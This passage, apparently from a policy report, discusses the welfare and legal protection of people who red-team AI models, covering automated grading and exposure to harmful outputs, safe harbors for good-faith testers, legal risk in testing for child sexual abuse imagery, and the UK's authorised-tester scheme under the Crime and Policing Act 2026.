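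Automation can also increase exposure, because developers may use the savings to run more tests. Suppose that 2.5% of a model's outputs are harmful. A team working by hand reads 5,000 outputs, about 125 of them harmful. With automation, it tests 100,000, and the grader marks 2,000 as harmful, 97,000 as harmless and 1,000 as uncertain. Half of the uncertain ones are harmful. The team reads all 1,000 uncertain outputs, 200 of those marked harmful and 300 of those marked harmless. If the grader's harmful and harmless labels are correct, the team now reads 700 harmful outputs.

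| | By hand | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs tested | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Outputs people read | 5,000 | 1,500 |
| Harmful outputs people read | 125 | About 700 |

The team reads 70% less in total but more than five times as much harmful material. It could reduce the number of harmful items it reads to about 300 by reading only 200 of the 1,000 uncertain cases. It would then know less about the other 800, though a sample may be enough to find the main faults. A developer that wants to protect its testers should therefore limit the number of harmful items each person sees, because the share of work that software does is a poor substitute for that number.

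Pendse and colleagues fear that the remaining cases may also be worse, which is plausible but unmeasured. The grader's uncertainty could come from extreme material unlike its training data, or from mild but borderline material, such as a crude joke. A developer could easily check by having testers rate the severity of the uncertain cases and of a random sample from before automation.

Gillespie and colleagues raise a different worry, that automation may make the remaining workers less visible and draw money away from their care. A small team is easier to overlook than a large one. They also cite Microsoft's red team, which argues that testing will always need a human element. That is a strong prediction given how quickly models are improving, but developers need people for this work now.

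### Safe harbors for good-faith testers

The duty of care should cover legal risk because a developer that asks someone to break a rule should protect her from the consequences. A tester who fears a lawsuit may also hesitate to report a fault or tell anyone how the work has affected her.

Unlike an employee, an independent tester may not have a company's permission to attack its model. A company's usage policy generally prohibits prompts that draw out a range of harmful outputs, including many that are legal, and violating that policy also breaches the terms of service. An outside tester can therefore breach a contract by using the same prompt that an employee is assigned to test.

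Longpre and colleagues, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), propose that developers make two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not take legal action against people who test its models in good faith and disclose faults responsibly. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not suspend their accounts for doing so. The second promise matters because a company can end someone's research by closing their account, without going to court.

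The hardest part is deciding who acted in good faith. A person who wants instructions for a crime can claim to be a researcher, so companies want some control over who is protected. But Longpre and colleagues argue that the company should not decide alone, since it could then withdraw protection from anyone whose findings embarrassed it. An independent reviewer could decide disputed cases under published rules.

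Companies have made some progress by protecting the testers they choose. In August 2024 Anthropic began paying invited researchers to look for faults in its safeguards. OpenAI ran a similar programme for biological risks in 2025 and required vetted participants to sign a confidentiality agreement. No major developer is publicly known to have made both promises to every good-faith tester.

Even a complete safe harbor would not pay for treatment if a tester fell ill. It also would not rule out prosecution, because a company can give up only its own legal claims. In 2022 the US Department of Justice adopted a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, but that policy does not cover other crimes.

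### When the test itself is a crime

Red-teamers can imitate most crimes without committing them, because the output is only text or a picture. But producing or keeping child sexual abuse material can itself be an offence, so a tester who gets a model to generate it may be committing a crime, whatever her motive.

In the United Kingdom it is illegal to make or possess child sexual abuse images, including wholly synthetic ones. Germany also punishes generating, possessing and distributing them, and *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) examines when a model's creators and providers can be liable under German law for what its users generate. AI-generated child sexual abuse material is generally illegal in the United States too. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, found no federal protection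 for companies or researchers who test whether models can produce it. Arkansas has an exception for testing, but a state can't protect anyone from federal prosecution.

Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* found that legal risk was hindering this kind of red-teaming at mainstream AI companies. An engineer at Thorn told Mithani that its staff would do more testing themselves if they knew which parts were lawful. Instead, they wait for feedback from partners authorized to hold the material, which slows the work.

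Indirect methods can fill only part of the gap. Testers may check a model for separate, lawful abilities and infer whether it could combine them unlawfully, but they can't be sure the inference is right. Automated classifiers are also hard to verify, because most organisations can't lawfully obtain the examples they would need to check them. Kale and colleagues call for audits that never produce an image, for example by examining the model's internal workings. Such audits would protect testers from prosecution and trauma, but they are still a research goal.

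American lawmakers could create a narrow exemption. Riana Pfefferkorn, a co-author of the Stanford report, told Mithani that legislation would have the most effect. The Justice Department could also publish a letter promising not to prosecute, though a later administration could withdraw it. To keep out offenders posing as researchers, Pfefferkorn suggests limiting the exemption to a particular company's employees and contractors. A law that covered only employees would leave freelance red-teamers exposed.

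Until the law changes, a developer must not ask or quietly encourage testers to break it, and no waiver or acknowledgement form can make an illegal test lawful. Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI*, guidance from an industry group, recommends realistic tests that stay within legal limits. The developer should have a lawyer set those limits for each country where testers work and explain them in plain language. It should also tell testers what to do if a model unexpectedly produces illegal material, since someone who copies an image to show a manager may commit a further offence.

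### The UK's scheme for authorised testers

The United Kingdom has passed a law that could remove this obstacle for some testers. In November 2025 the government announced that it would let AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes abuse images, become authorised testers (*New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025)). Later that month, a minister told the House of Lords that developers and safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy from testing" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025)).

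Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 came into force on 29 June 2026. It does not itself give anyone a defence. The scheme needs two further steps:

1. The Secretary of State makes regulations that create defences to some or all of the offences listed in the Act.
2. The Secretary of State authorises particular people or organisations to carry out tests, with any conditions attached.

No such regulations are publicly known. A developer in London that began testing based on the Act alone would therefore risk prosecution.

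Under the Act, testers must aim to find out whether a technology was made or adapted to create prohibited material, or whether someone could use it to do so. The regulations may let the Secretary of State change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and may make breaking a condition an offence punishable with a fine. They may also require testers to pay fees to recover the government's costs.

Besides images of children, the list of offences includes possessing extreme pornography, creating fake intimate images of adults, and possessing written advice on abusing children. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025) explained that the government had widened an earlier version of the power, partly to cover advice on grooming. Testers who work only with text may therefore need authorisation too. The Melbourne company's test for fake nudes of real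 people would also carry a legal risk in Britain, unless it used pictures of consenting adults.

The Act also creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool for generating sexual abuse images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence was not yet in force in late August 2026. According to the government's factsheet on the Act, the offence is aimed at offenders and will not criminalise AI developers, but the testing defence could allow suitable organisations to possess such tools for examination. Good intentions alone may therefore not protect an organisation that wants to study one.

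The scheme could protect testers' health as well as their legal position. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says it will consult experts on conditions that protect researchers' well-being, and expects the government to authorise only a few organisations (*Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*). If the conditions included a limit on viewing and paid care after the project, a company that ignored them could lose its permission to test. Few of the promises developers now make to red-teamers carry such a penalty. However, the Act allows conditions without requiring any on well-being, so this protection depends on which conditions the government sets.

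The regulations also need to specify who else a company's authorisation covers. If a developer sends the work to a vendor in Manchester, the vendor's employees must know before they open the first file whether the defence covers them. The safest rule for workers would name every permitted employer and contractor and forbid further outsourcing.

Some campaigners want testing to be compulsory. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* quotes a call for a "mandatory duty" on developers to use the scheme. This would stop a company from skipping tests to avoid finding out that its model can produce abuse imagery. It would also increase the number of people who might see the material, which makes strict conditions on their exposure more important.

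### Deadlines, costs and real conflicts

| Conflict | What time or money can solve | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring and accuracy | Slower work and a better tool | Some judgements need the original |
| Short sessions | More testers or a later finish | Long conversations are harder to test |
| Rotation and expertise | A second specialist and more varied duties | A few kinds of knowledge are very scarce |
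| Right to refuse | Equal pay for other work and more recruits | Perhaps nobody suitable will agree |
| Secrecy and support | A clearer contract, at almost no cost | Details of unrepaired faults |
| Automation | Better graders and smaller samples | New and uncertain cases need a person |
| Illegal material | Legal advice and research on indirect tests | Direct tests need a change in the law |

Deadlines can sometimes justify longer hours for testers. If someone discovers that a model already in public use gives dangerous advice to suicidal people, each day of delay may lead to deaths. The developer could reasonably ask willing testers to work longer for a day or two, with extra pay and rest afterwards. It has a much weaker case before a launch, because it chose the date and the public is not yet exposed to the model.

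A developer may find no lawful way to test a feature, or nobody who will test it on fair terms. It can then delay the feature or release the model without it. An image generator that can't draw realistic people, for example, is less useful to customers, but testers have much less to look for.
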